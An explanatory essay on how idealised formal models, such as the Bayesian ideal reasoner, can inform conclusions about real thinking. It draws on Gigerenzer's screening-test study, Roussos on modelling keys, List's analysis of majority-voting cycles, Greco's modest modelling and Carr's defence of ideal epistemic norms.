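# Studying idealised models in place of real thinking: when it works and when it misleads

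## What does it mean to study a model in place of real thinking?

Philosophers, psychologists, economists and theorists of artificial agents often study thinking through a formal model, a simplified and usually mathematical description of a thinker whose beliefs and choices follow exact rules. The best-known such thinker is the Bayesian reasoner, who holds beliefs in numerical degrees and revises them by the laws of probability. Researchers prove results about this reasoner and then draw conclusions about people. The actual thinking they want to understand, whether a person's or a system's, is the model's *target*. Nobody thinks exactly as the Bayesian reasoner does, so researchers need to explain how and when studying this reasoner could teach them about actual thinking.

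### One test result and three questions

Suppose a disease affects 1% of the people in a region. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. If someone tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and the test flags nine of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy people. So 98 people test positive, and nine of them, a little over 9%, are ill.

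The figures come from breast-cancer screening. In *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports giving the problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them believed the answer was 80% to 90%, and another 19% believed it was 1%. He and four co-authors explain in *Scientific American Mind* (2009) that the doctors had four answers to choose from: 81%, nine in ten, one in ten, and 1%. Only 21% chose the correct answer, one in ten, slightly fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

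The tally of answers doesn't show how the doctors reached them. Those who were wrong may have picked a figure from the question or subtracted one from another. Either method could lead to one of the options, since the test's detection rate is 90%, the disease's prevalence is 1%, and 81 is 90 minus 9. Some of the doctors who were right may not have calculated anything either. The article in Scientific American Mind points out that a gynaecologist could simply have remembered that about one in ten women with a positive screening mammogram has cancer.

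The case raises three separate questions: what the right answer is, how doctors actually reach theirs, and what would help them reach a better one. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, calls the models that address these questions normative, descriptive and prescriptive, respectively.

A normative model provides a standard for evaluating judgments. Baron holds that such a standard must be justified independently of what people do, typically by a philosophical or mathematical argument. Polling another thousand gynaecologists, for example, would not change the model's answer of 9%.

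Polling is the right way to answer the descriptive question. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* surveyed 553 primary-care practitioners and found that they overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. Its introduction cites earlier evidence that, in their daily work, most practitioners do not use the probability methods they learnt. A study of 414 doctors, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, found that their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before testing was 10%, in a scenario where the evidence supported 0.2%. These errors matter for reading Gigerenzer's result, because he gave his doctors the prevalence and they had only to combine it with the other figures. In a clinic, the doctor must also estimate the prevalence, and can get it badly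 wrong.

Most medical students who learn Bayes' rule, the formula for combining the three figures, have forgotten it a few weeks after the exam, according to Gigerenzer in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*. To help doctors, he recommends counting people instead, as in the calculation above, a format he calls natural frequencies. After one session on it, 87% of his gynaecologists could find the right answer, though this was a single audience tested soon after learning the method. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies, against 4% with probabilities, a large gain that still leaves most answers wrong. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, so, as Gigerenzer remarks, the choice between them makes no difference to a computer program, though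 it does to a person.

Baron gives reasons for keeping the three questions apart. If we derived the standard of good judgment from what people do, on the assumption that people are rational, we would conclude that they are rational and need no help. If we instead gave people the standard as a procedure, working through it could take more time than the better decision is worth, which would make the standard self-defeating as advice. Baron presents all this as the standard view in his field, but it has critics. *From Is to Ought*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers on normative models, lists his paper under "the standard picture", alongside replies to those who reject it.

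### Inquiry at one remove

The 9% came from a very small model. *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (Roussos, 2021) describes how formal epistemologists, who study belief with mathematical tools, usually work. They translate a question from ordinary language into a formal language, study the formal object, and turn the results back into conclusions about belief or decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a similar account of models in the natural and social sciences. For the medical test, the procedure has four steps.

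1. *Specify the model.* Imagine a reasoner with opinions on only two matters, whether this patient has the disease and whether the test comes out positive. Give her the figures 1%, 90% and 9%.
2. *Derive results inside the model.* Bayes' rule, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* writes out for these same figures, gives (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09), or about 0.0917.
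3. *Translate the results with a key.* A key is a set of rules, often unstated, for turning results about the model into claims about the target. Here 0.0917 stands for a degree of confidence, and its last two digits stand for nothing at all.
4. *Attribute the translated result to the target.* A doctor who knows these figures, and knows nothing else that bears on this patient, should be about 9% confident that she is ill.

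Only the second step is pure mathematics. If the patient came in because she had found a lump, 1% is the wrong starting figure for her, and a correct derivation will not fix that.

Gigerenzer, by contrast, studied thinkers directly by asking gynaecologists a question and counting their replies. He could not have derived that 60% of them would answer between 80% and 90%. But the replies alone did not show which answer was correct, and someone had to work that out from the model before anyone could call the majority mistaken.

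The first two steps are the same for a person who wants to judge doctors and for a person who wants to predict what they will say. If 0.0917 is read as a forecast of gynaecologists' answers, the same derivation gives a prediction that was wrong for about four in five of them. Roussos concludes that a model is normative because someone uses it for a normative purpose. He disagrees with the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, for whom a normative model is one meant to fit normative facts, such as the fact that believing a contradiction is irrational. Roussos points to decision theory, where economists predict choices with the same mathematics that philosophers use to evaluate them. Titelbaum could insist that the economists have borrowed a normative model. That seems a less natural description, since the mathematics stays the same when economists use it, and Roussos's usage lets us say simply that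 one model has a descriptive use and a normative use.

### The reasoner inside the model

A *credence* is a degree of belief, represented by a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the probability axioms in a simple form, for a finite list of possibilities of which exactly one is true:

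- no credence is negative;
- the credences in the possibilities add up to 1;
- the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

Credences that obey these axioms are *coherent*. The encyclopedia's example of incoherence is a person with a credence of 0.75 in some proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If she is willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false, she will spend $105 on the two bets and collect $100 whatever happens. Credences can be coherent without matching the evidence, however. A doctor whose credence that a patient has breast cancer is 0.10, when the evidence supports 0.002, can be coherent as long as her credence that the patient does not have it is 0.90.

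The axioms govern credences at one moment, and a further rule, *conditionalisation*, covers how they change. After someone learns E, their new credence in a hypothesis H equals their old credence in H given E. The example of the 1,000 people illustrates this.

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 9 | 1 |
| Healthy | 89 | 901 |

Dividing each number in the table by 1,000 gives the reasoner's credences before the test. When the result is positive, she sets the right-hand column to zero because the result excludes those possibilities. She then multiplies both numbers in the left-hand column by the same factor, a little over 10, so that her credences again add up to 1. Her credence in disease rises from 0.01 to about 0.092. The ratio of 9 to 89 stays the same because a positive result is compatible with both remaining possibilities and so by itself gives her no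 reason to favour either.

A patient person with a pencil could meet the requirements described so far, but the axioms' requirements about logic are harder to meet. If one statement follows from another, a coherent reasoner is at least as confident in the one that follows. Roussos takes an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which a man named Yasho is more confident that Sonya is both a political activist and an accountant than that she is an accountant. The second statement follows from the first, so Yasho is incoherent, and a moment's thought would show him why. But the same requirement holds even when it would take five hundred pages to prove that one statement follows from another. A reasoner who always satisfies it is certain of every logical truth and recognises every logical consequence, a property known as *logical omniscience*. Roussos observes that such a reasoner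 would fully believe every truth of mathematics.

The *ideal reasoner* is a fictional thinker who meets all the conditions of a model like this one and has no limits on time, memory or computation. Hájek and Lin (2017) contrast traditional epistemology, which is typically about what we humans know and believe, with Bayesian epistemology, whose "poster child" is an ideally rational agent.

### Distorting, omitting, and two senses of "ideal"

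An *idealisation* is a deliberate distortion or omission that makes the model easier to study than its target. Philosophers of science call the distortions Galilean and the omissions Aristotelian. A physicist makes a Galilean idealisation by treating the ice of a rink as frictionless when its friction is only low. An astronomer makes an Aristotelian idealisation by tracking only the positions of the planets and leaving out their other properties, which seem irrelevant to the problem.

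The Bayesian reasoner involves both kinds of idealisation. Roussos classes two assumptions as Galilean. One is that credences are continuous, so they can take any value between 0 and 1, and the other is that the reasoner has a credence for every proposition. Real doctors don't have such fine-grained credences, and they have no opinion about many things. His example of an Aristotelian idealisation is that decision theory leaves out all of a person's psychology except belief and desire. In the medical case, the modeller leaves out the doctor's tiredness, her memory of last week's patient, and her worry about missing a tumour.

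It is not always obvious whether an assumption distorts the thing being studied or removes part of it. In *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, the philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki (2009) reads the economist's assumption that people have perfect information as a removal, although it looks like a distortion that adds a fantastic mental power. On his reading, the economist leaves out the searching for, acquiring and processing of information. Logical omniscience can be read the same way, as removing the labour of working things out. Leaving that out may be harmless for an economist interested in prices, but it is a good part of the subject for someone studying thinking.

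"Ideal" can mean simplified or perfect. A frictionless plane is ideal only in the first sense, but an ideal reasoner may be ideal in both, as Roussos notes, so we have to classify each of her features separately. Most Bayesians think a thinker ought to conditionalise on the evidence, whereas having a credence exact to the ninth decimal place is a mathematical convenience. Philosophers disagree about logical omniscience. Some consider it a genuine ideal. Others, on Roussos's account, accept only that a thinker should not have less credence in a claim than in something she knows entails it, and then assume for simplicity that she knows all the entailments. For them, omniscience is an *artefact*, a result that an idealisation produces and that we should not attribute to the target. Philosophers also dispute whether even the features that count as perfections bind people who cannot attain them.

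### Surrogates and substitutes

A person can carry out the first two steps of indirect inquiry and never get to the others. Mäki calls a model a *surrogate* when the modeller examines it "with a view to indirectly acquiring information" about the target. He calls it a *substitute* when the modeller examines its properties with no further concern for the target, so that the model becomes "a freely floating subject of inquiry". The same equations can be either, depending on how people use them. For example, someone who calculates 0.0917 to advise gynaecologists is using a surrogate, while someone who proves theorems about conditionalisation over infinitely many propositions, and does not mind whether they bear on any thinker, has a substitute.

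Surrogates can also fail, if the model turns out not to resemble its target in the respects that matter. Mäki calls this a weak failure. He calls substitutes strong failures of representation, because the modeller never raises the issue of resemblance. He still considers exploring a model for its own properties an honourable scientific activity. He adds that one group of researchers may do the exploring while another draws the conclusions about the world, in which case the community as a whole is treating the model as a surrogate.

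This makes it hard to prove that a model is a mere substitute. Mäki lists replies an economist could give to the charge: that the connection with the target is real but very indirect, that it will become evident as the model develops, or that the work should yield tools for building surrogates later. He doesn't expect the matter to be easy to settle. Any of these replies may be true, but a modeller can give the last two at almost any time, whether or not the model ever connects with the target. They therefore carry little weight until somebody can point to a result that carried over from the model to the target.

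Mäki was writing about economics, where the target is mostly what people and markets do, so his notion of resemblance needs some adjusting for normative uses. The ideal reasoner and most of the gynaecologists give different answers, but in a normative use this is not a defect in the model, because the difference shows that the doctors are mistaken. The reasoner must still face the same question as the doctor, with the same information. It is much less clear whether she must also share the doctor's means of answering it, including the few minutes per patient and the unreliable memory for formulas. This hardly matters with three percentages and one test, because the doctor can do the sum, but most of what people think about is not that simple. The general question is therefore when an ideal reasoner can serve as a surrogate for a real one, and when she has become a substitute without anyone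 noticing. A bolder question is whether a person who cares only about real thinking may, under some conditions, still reason almost entirely about the model.

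## How can a false model give true conclusions?

A famous caricature shows Winston Churchill as a bulldog standing on Britain. Bulldogs are pugnacious, and the dog's stance brings this out. Viewers understand that the artist is calling Churchill pugnacious, and they don't conclude that he was actually a dog.

Roussos uses the caricature to explain how a formal model can misdescribe people and still be about them. He draws on the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, for whom an object X represents a target Y as a Z. In the caricature, X is the drawing, Y is Churchill and Z is a bulldog. In the medical example, X is a set of equations, Y is a doctor, and Z is a reasoner with exact and coherent credences. So philosophers can call the same equations a model of ideal agents and a model of us, just as the drawing is both a picture of a dog and a picture of Churchill.

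Viewers of the caricature need to know which of the dog's properties to carry over to the man. In a scientific model, the key provides this information. The philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen borrow the term from maps. A blue line on a road map stands for a river, but readers don't infer the river's width from the line's width.

A key specifies which conclusions the modeller draws, but it does not justify them. The caricaturist already had a view of Churchill's temperament and put it into the drawing. A modeller hopes to learn something that nobody put into the model, so they need a reason to believe that the result comes from features the target shares, or ought to share.

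Roussos discusses a proposal by Lukas Beck and Marcel Jahn about where that reason could come from. They hold that we can trust a normative model, and extend it to new cases, once it fits judgments we have already justified independently. Even a machine-learning system whose workings nobody understands would qualify. Roussos objects that success in old cases gives us no reason to expect success in new ones unless we can explain it. Scientists extend a model when they think it has captured a stable mechanism. He also objects that the proposal gives us no way to tell where a model stops being reliable. He suggests instead that we examine the idealisations and ask what justifies each one.

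### Four justifications for an idealisation

Physicists often calculate how objects fall as if there were no air. The philosopher Alan Musgrave distinguished three justifications for an assumption like this, which Roussos reports:

- *Negligible effect.* Air slows a steel ball dropped from a table so little that it makes no difference to the question.
- *Restricted domain.* The physicist applies the model only to falls in which air resistance is negligible, and makes no claim about feathers.
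- *Temporary aid.* Air resistance matters, but including it now would make the problem too hard. The physicist leaves it out until the rest of the model works, and hopes to put it back later.

The physicist ignores air resistance in each case, but what she can conclude depends on her reason for ignoring it. If its effect is negligible, she can apply the result as it stands. If she has limited the result to certain cases, she must first check that the case at hand is one of them. If the assumption is a temporary aid, she should be wary of drawing any conclusion about real falls until she has added air resistance to the model.

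Roussos adds a fourth justification for normative models, which is that the target ought to be the way the model represents it. For example, nobody should be less confident in a statement than in another that entails it, a requirement Yasho violated in his opinions about Sonya. An economist might assume that people satisfy this requirement because violations are rare enough to ignore, but that justification fails if violations turn out to be common. A philosopher who assumes it because people ought to satisfy it doesn't have this problem, since violations like Yasho's are mistakes by the people who commit them.

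The fourth justification applies only to normative uses. Roussos criticises economists who set out to describe choices but defend the transitivity of preference (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C) by calling it a norm. The claim that people ought to have transitive preferences is not evidence that they do. The economists would have to add that people acknowledge the norm and mostly follow it, which is a factual claim that could be false.

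Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that modellers often ought to leave out the truth, because too much detail hides the pattern. Musgrave's justifications, by contrast, treat a falsehood as something to excuse. One of Elgin's examples is a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Physicists treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The simplified equations explain why different liquids take the same shape as they break. Elgin argues that a full calculation for one tap and one liquid, even if someone could do it, would not show that gravity is irrelevant at that point or that other liquids behave the same way.

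She makes a similar claim about economics. No individual is close to being economically rational, but she thinks models of rational agents work because people's departures from rationality cancel out in the aggregate. This happens only if the departures go in different directions. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists were wrong in the same direction, so averaging their answers would not have produced anything near 9%. Even where errors cancel, the model is informative about the market but is a poor guide to how any one buyer thinks.

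### An artefact in full: cycles in majority voting

How an idealisation can mislead is easier to see when mathematicians have worked out exactly what it does. The best example is about how a group of perfectly consistent voters ranks its options, not how any one person thinks.

*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three candidates, A, B and C. One voter ranks the candidates ABC, from first to last, another ranks them BCA, and the third ranks them CAB. The table shows which candidate each voter prefers in each head-to-head contest.

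| Contest | ABC voter | BCA voter | CAB voter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

The majority's preferences form a cycle, and no candidate is a *Condorcet winner*, someone who beats every other candidate head to head.

To estimate how often such cycles occur, theorists usually begin by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, an assumption they call the impartial culture. With three candidates there are six rankings, so three voters can combine them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. There is a cycle when the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. The voters can divide each set among themselves in six ways, so there is a cycle in 12 of the 216 cases, or 5.6%.

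The rate rises with the number of voters. The probabilities Harrison-Trainor lists imply a rate of 6.9% for five voters and 8.0% for eleven, approaching 8.8% as the electorate grows. The rate also rises with the number of candidates. With ten candidates and a very large electorate, there is no Condorcet winner almost half the time. Roussos recalls that such results caused much concern that democracy might be irrational.

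Real elections lack a Condorcet winner much less often than 8.8% of the time, or about one election in eleven. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a race that had none, and could cite only one earlier documented example, a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, among the hundreds of ranked-choice elections that researchers had checked.

Roussos traces the discrepancy to the impartial culture, which he splits into two assumptions. One is a norm of democracy, that voters may hold any ranking they like. The other is a descriptive idealisation, that all the rankings are equally common. The high rate of cycles depends on the descriptive one. His evidence is a proof by the philosopher Christian List, published as an appendix to an article List wrote with Robert Goodin. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, begins from a condition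 he credits to Nicholas Miller. Pair each ranking with its reverse, so that ABC goes with CBA, BCA with ACB, and CAB with BAC. Two voters with opposite rankings cancel out in every head-to-head contest, so only the surplus within each pair matters. The majority's preferences form a cycle exactly when two things are true:

- the three surpluses all favour ABC, BCA and CAB, or all favour their reverses;
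- no surplus is as large as the other two put together.

Now suppose that the chance of a voter holding ABC is one percentage point higher than one in six, and the chance of CAB is one point lower. A and B are still level, but each now leads C by 51% to 49%. In a large enough electorate, C will lose to both, so there can be no cycle, whichever of A and B wins. Among 101 voters, the expected lead over C is two votes, but chance typically moves the result by about ten, so cycles remain nearly as common as before. Among a million voters, the expected lead is 20,000 and chance typically moves the result by about 1,000, so cycles practically disappear.

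Roussos quotes List's conclusion that suitable departures from equal likelihood, however slight, make the probability of a cycle approach zero as the electorate grows. List also proves that other departures make a cycle almost certain in a large electorate. For example, if the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each become one percentage point more likely, and their reverses one point less, then A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, all by 51% to 49%. List says it is an empirical question which kind of departure is more common, but he thinks the kind that removes cycles is more plausible, because its conditions are easier to meet and observed cycles are rare.

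Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) strengthen the case against the 8.8% figure in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. They prove that, with three candidates and as the electorate grows without limit, cycles are most likely when all rankings are equally likely, unless the distribution of preferences already has a cycle built into it. The proof does not extend to electorates of a fixed size. Suppose slightly more than half of the population ranks the candidates ABC and the rest divide evenly between BCA and CAB. Three voters drawn from this population form a cycle almost 19% of the time, over three times the rate when all rankings are equally likely.

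The 8.8% is therefore an artefact. It depends on an exact balance that no real electorate is likely to have, and a small change in that balance can send the rate towards zero or 100%. But real elections can lack a Condorcet winner, as one in Oakland did. With a sensible key, we could conclude from this model that majority voting can fail to produce such a winner, but not how often it does.

### Changing the idealisations

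List's proof is an example of *sensitivity analysis*, in which a modeller varies a number in the model to see how the result changes. *Robustness analysis* compares models with different idealisations to see whether they agree. Both help identify artefacts, but agreement between models can be misleading.

Agreement among models doesn't show that a result would hold without an idealisation they all share. Tsetlin and his co-authors describe voting simulations by Jones and colleagues, who thought it unrealistic that voters never rank two candidates equally. When Jones and colleagues allowed such ties, the rate of cycles among 1,000,001 voters fell from 8.8% to 5.6% (the match with the three-voter figure is a coincidence). Cycles survived this substantial change to the model, but that doesn't make them a robust result, because both versions kept every pair of candidates exactly level in the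 population as a whole. Tsetlin and colleagues prove that, in the limit, only this balance can produce cycles in a three-candidate model whose population has no built-in cycle.

Jones and colleagues thought their more realistic assumption helped explain why observed cycles are so rare. The proof undermines this too, because almost any change to the impartial culture, realistic or not, would have lowered the rate of cycles. A revised model can fit the data better even if it gets nothing right about what causes them.

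Roussos describes how we could remove the false assumptions from a normative model. We would keep the norms, replace the descriptive idealisations with less extreme ones, and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, we have some support for thinking that it binds real people, and more if it still follows after several rounds. He is pessimistic about how often anyone can do this. Margaret Morrison has argued that it is often impossible in modern physics. Philosophers have a further difficulty, because their assumptions are rarely numbers that they can reduce gradually, as a physicist can with friction.

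Sometimes a philosopher can construct such a scale. Welfare economists used to assume either that we can fully compare how well off different people are or that we cannot compare them at all. Amartya Sen defined degrees of partial comparability between the two and asked which results held at each degree. Logical omniscience is harder to adjust. The standard Bayesian model builds logical relations into the way it represents propositions, so two logically equivalent sentences always get the same credence, however different they look. The model therefore cannot describe someone who accepts one and doubts the other. Describing her requires a different and usually more complicated model.

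### A carefully stated key

A modeller who cannot remove an idealisation can still state precisely what follows from it. Roussos's example is the *coherent extendibility* thesis, which concerns people who have no opinion on some comparisons.

Suppose Ana thinks A more likely than B, and B more likely than C, but has never compared A with C. The standard model assigns a credence to every proposition, so its reasoner always has a view on how likely A is compared with C. If we read the model literally, Ana is irrational for lacking such a view. Most philosophers who think gaps in opinion are permissible would reject this verdict, but they don't want to give up transitivity either.

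Under coherent extendibility, gaps in someone's opinions are harmless if they could all be filled without incoherence. Ana's gap is harmless because she could fill it by judging A more likely than C. Ben thinks A more likely than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, and has never compared A with C or B with D. Every group of three propositions includes a pair he hasn't compared, so no group of three shows a failure of transitivity. But no way of filling his gaps would make his judgments transitive, so he is at fault even though his opinions are incomplete.

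The key also determines how to read the numbers. If A, B and C are the only possibilities, credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would fit Ana's judgments, but so would 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We can attribute the order of the numbers to her, because it comes from comparisons she has made, but not their exact values. This is the wrong model for working out whether Ana should form an opinion about A and C, because it represents her as already having one.

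### Theory or model?

Few philosophers write out a key like this, and some would deny that they need one. Roussos poses a dilemma for them in a 2025 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. They are either offering a theory, by which he means a set of universal claims to be read literally and judged by their truth, or modelling.

Suppose Bayesian epistemology is a theory. If some of its odd assumptions are not norms, it contains plain falsehoods about real people, and its users have no method for separating these from the claims they should take seriously. If all of the assumptions are norms, then rationality requires a credence in every proposition, and mathematicians who were unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved were irrational. Roussos finds this plainly wrong. Philosophers who defend unreachable ideals, such as Jennifer Carr, could accept omniscience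 as a standard without blaming the mathematicians. But they would have to defend every other assumption this way too, including credences exact to the ninth decimal place.

Roussos considers two ways a theorist might try to avoid modelling. She might restrict the theory to people with complete opinions, as the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa does with preferences. Or she might say that omniscience is a problem for her colleagues to fix while she works on something else. Roussos replies that both are still modelling strategies. In Musgrave's terms, the first restricts the theory's domain and the second adopts a temporary aid.

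Modelling has its own drawbacks, chiefly limited scope. A Bayesian can say that her model is about empirical uncertainty, such as whether a patient is ill, and not about uncertainty in logic or mathematics, so a counterexample involving an unproved theorem does not refute it. But she can no longer argue, as philosophers like to, that rational people must have some property because the best account of rational belief has it, since the property may be an artefact of the model. At most, her model supports a norm within its domain, and she may conjecture that the norm holds more widely.

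Rosanna Keefe rejects this trade-off in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), a book about words such as "tall" that have no sharp boundary. According to Roussos, she wants a true description of vague language and asks readers to take every implication of her account literally. She doesn't allow herself to dismiss part of the mathematics as an artefact, as modellers can, so a single counterexample can refute it.

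Keefe's position is attractive because a modeller who calls every embarrassing result an artefact can never be wrong, and readers learn nothing from that modeller's successes. Roussos answers that modellers should state a model's scope and key in advance. The voting example suggests that they should also show which assumption an unwelcome result depends on, as List proved for the high rate of cycles. Philosophers who call logical omniscience an artefact should likewise be able to say which of their other conclusions survive without it. Roussos thinks that epistemologists have done far too little of this work. He is probably right that Bayesian epistemology is better described as modelling, but Keefe's suspicion of modellers is also reasonable until they do more of it.

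### A patchwork of models

The epistemologist Daniel Greco thinks a model's limited scope is nothing to regret. In *Idealization in Epistemology* (2023), he contrasts ambitious modellers, who hope for a single accurate theory of their subject, with modest ones. Modest modellers settle for "a collection of models, each partial and less than fully accurate" (quoted in Roussos 2024, *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*). They use judgment to choose among these models and do not expect to find a master framework with rules for choosing.

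The physical sciences have similar patchworks of models. Physicists treat water as a continuous, incompressible fluid when they study waves, and as a collection of moving particles when they study how ink spreads through it. They don't think either model must replace the other.

Greco applies the idea to a familiar complaint about conditionalisation, which is that a reasoner who conditionalises on a piece of evidence becomes certain of it and can never doubt it again. In the medical example, she becomes certain that the patient's test was positive. If the laboratory later reports that it may have mixed up the samples, she cannot take the news into account, because the model has only four possibilities and none involves a mix-up. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule under which evidence can raise a credence without making it certain, but Greco argues that this rule also has trouble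 with news that undermines earlier evidence. The modest modeller builds a larger model when the problem calls for one, in this case a model that includes the possibility of swapped samples. She has a problem only if she claimed that the original model would handle anything she might learn later.

This reply is sensible, but it relies on the modeller knowing which possibilities matter. In a textbook problem, the author supplies them. A doctor who has never heard of the laboratory's mix-ups doesn't know she needs the larger model.

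The philosopher David Thorstad, in his review *Idealization in epistemology*, supports modest modelling but thinks Greco is not modest enough about Bayesian models. Greco argues that we never need to model people as simply believing something, because models with credences can do everything that models with plain beliefs can. One objection is that credences may be too demanding for people with limited time and memory, who might reason better with plain beliefs. Greco answers that such people can use Bayesian models of small worlds, which are decision problems whose states, acts and outcomes are listed in advance. Thorstad finds little argument for this answer, and points out that Bayesian accounts of human thinking have done better in some domains, such as perception, than in others. He accepts that a Bayesian model might be preferable for its simplicity, but wants modellers to show this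 case by case. Roussos notices the same tension, and suspects that the book combines a general method with Greco's own opinions in particular debates. If so, someone else could adopt the method and keep plain beliefs.

Thorstad's other objection concerns whether there is any fact about what a person believes. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The usual explanation is that his mind contained separate fragments which he never brought together. Greco instead attributes to Lewis a single, consistent set of beliefs, but which set depends on what the modeller wants to explain. One set explains why Lewis took the street to go east, and another explains where he thought the railway went. Greco also doubts that people's actual credences must be incoherent just because modelling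 them as coherent is an idealisation.

Thorstad has no objection to this as advice about modelling, since even researchers who study human limitations sometimes model people as coherent to focus on something else. As a claim about minds, though, it seems to mean dismissing a large body of research on human inconsistency. It also causes trouble for normative models, because we can't criticise Yasho for incoherence unless there is a fact about how confident he is. Thorstad suggests that Greco could borrow from the quasi-realists, philosophers who explain how we can keep making evaluative statements without assuming there are evaluative facts behind them. That strategy would need further work here, because a psychological fact about Yasho is missing, not only an evaluative one.

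As Thorstad says, a modest modeller doesn't have to follow Greco this far. Physicists use two incompatible models of water without concluding that there is no fact about what water is made of. They use facts about what it is made of to explain why each model works where it does. Similarly, we could call the 8.8% an artefact because there are real electorates, with real preferences, that the model misdescribes. If there were no fact about what Lewis believed apart from our purposes in modelling him, it would be hard to say what an idealised model of him had distorted.

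## Why should a standard that nobody can meet matter to real thinkers?

Philosophers who call logical omniscience an artefact of the model don't have to explain why people lack it, but those who call it a genuine ideal have more to explain. On their view, a person falls short of perfect rationality if she doubts a true but unproved theorem or forgets some of her evidence, so everyone who has ever lived is irrational by this standard.

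Jennifer Carr defends such standards in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*. Her colleagues often ask her why anyone should study norms that apply only to fictional creatures. She replies that the norms apply to us, and that we simply fail to satisfy them. She then answers three challenges:

- *It changes the subject.* We ordinarily call many people rational. If ideal epistemology implies that nobody is, then either our ordinary judgments are badly wrong or philosophers mean something else by the word.
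- *"Ought" implies "can".* It seems unfair to say that people ought to do what they cannot do, and nobody can be logically omniscient.
- *It is pointless.* If everyone fails, the standard doesn't separate someone who weighs evidence carefully from a conspiracy theorist in a tinfoil hat.

### One ranking, different limits

Carr's answer starts from the ordinary meaning of "ought". She uses a theory by the linguist Angelika Kratzer, in which the context of a sentence supplies a ranking of possibilities from best to worst and a set of circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. A person ought to do something if they do it in all the best possibilities that those circumstances allow.

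Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6 p.m. She ought to return them by then. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. She cannot do both, yet a librarian could say both without contradicting herself. In each case the librarian ranks the possibilities by the library's rules, but when she says Kerry ought to return the books tomorrow, she considers only possibilities in which Kerry is an hour away and so cannot be on time.

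Carr thinks that judgments of rationality work the same way. People ought to conditionalise on everything they learn and never forget it. But someone who has forgotten part of her evidence ought to have credences that fit the part she remembers. Both judgments use the same ranking of belief states, but only the more lenient one holds her forgetting fixed. The ideal standard holds no mental limits fixed, and ordinary standards approach it as we hold fewer of them fixed. So ideal epistemologists are still studying the same rationality that ordinary judgments are about.

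"Can" is as flexible as "ought". Carr says that she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, meaning that her skeleton allows it and she could do it after a few years of stretching. It is also true that she can't, because she would fall on her face if she tried now. The "can" that goes with the ideal "ought" may require little more than that a thing is possible at all. A strict reading of "ought implies can" would also excuse too much. People with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and they invent elaborate stories when they see proof that it doesn't. In one clear sense they cannot believe otherwise, but their belief is a textbook case of irrationality.

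A standard that nobody can meet need not be pointless, because it can come with rules for people who fall short. Under a library's rules, a borrower with an overdue book should pay the fine, and if she doesn't, she should answer the collection agency's calls. Carr sketches similar fallback rules for belief. A thinker should have reasonable starting credences and conditionalise on all her evidence. If her starting credences were unreasonable, she should break the rule of conditionalisation and adopt the credences that reasonable ones would have led to. If she cannot remember all her evidence, she should use what she remembers.

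### Is the ideal free of convention?

Amartya Sen has argued against ideal theories in political philosophy by pointing out that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Similarly, we might compare two imperfect ways of forming beliefs without describing a perfect one. Carr answers that the top of the ranking is special because only judgments about the top depend on neither convention nor what a speaker happens to hold fixed.

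She assumes that we call beliefs rational or irrational to encourage one another to reason in ways that lead to the truth, so that we can trust what others tell us. Trust works best among people who share standards. No human can use every valid rule of inference, so a community has to settle on a manageable set, and many different sets would do equally well. The choice among them is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

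Her example is a character called Fictional Lagrange, who jumps straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7, for instance, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). His inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess and not count his belief as rational. An ideal reasoner is allowed to make the same leap. Ordinary standards therefore sometimes forbid what the ideal permits, so they are not just a relaxed version of it.

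Convention also affects which limits we accept as excuses. We excuse people for forgetting things and for calculating slowly, but not for racial bias or for overrating their own driving. Carr finds no sharp principle behind this distinction. Overconfidence may be as universal as forgetting, and people can train their memories just as they can work on their biases. We also don't adjust the standard for each person, although we do in ethics. Carr says, for example, that Jeff Bezos may owe charity a sum that the rest of us could not pay.

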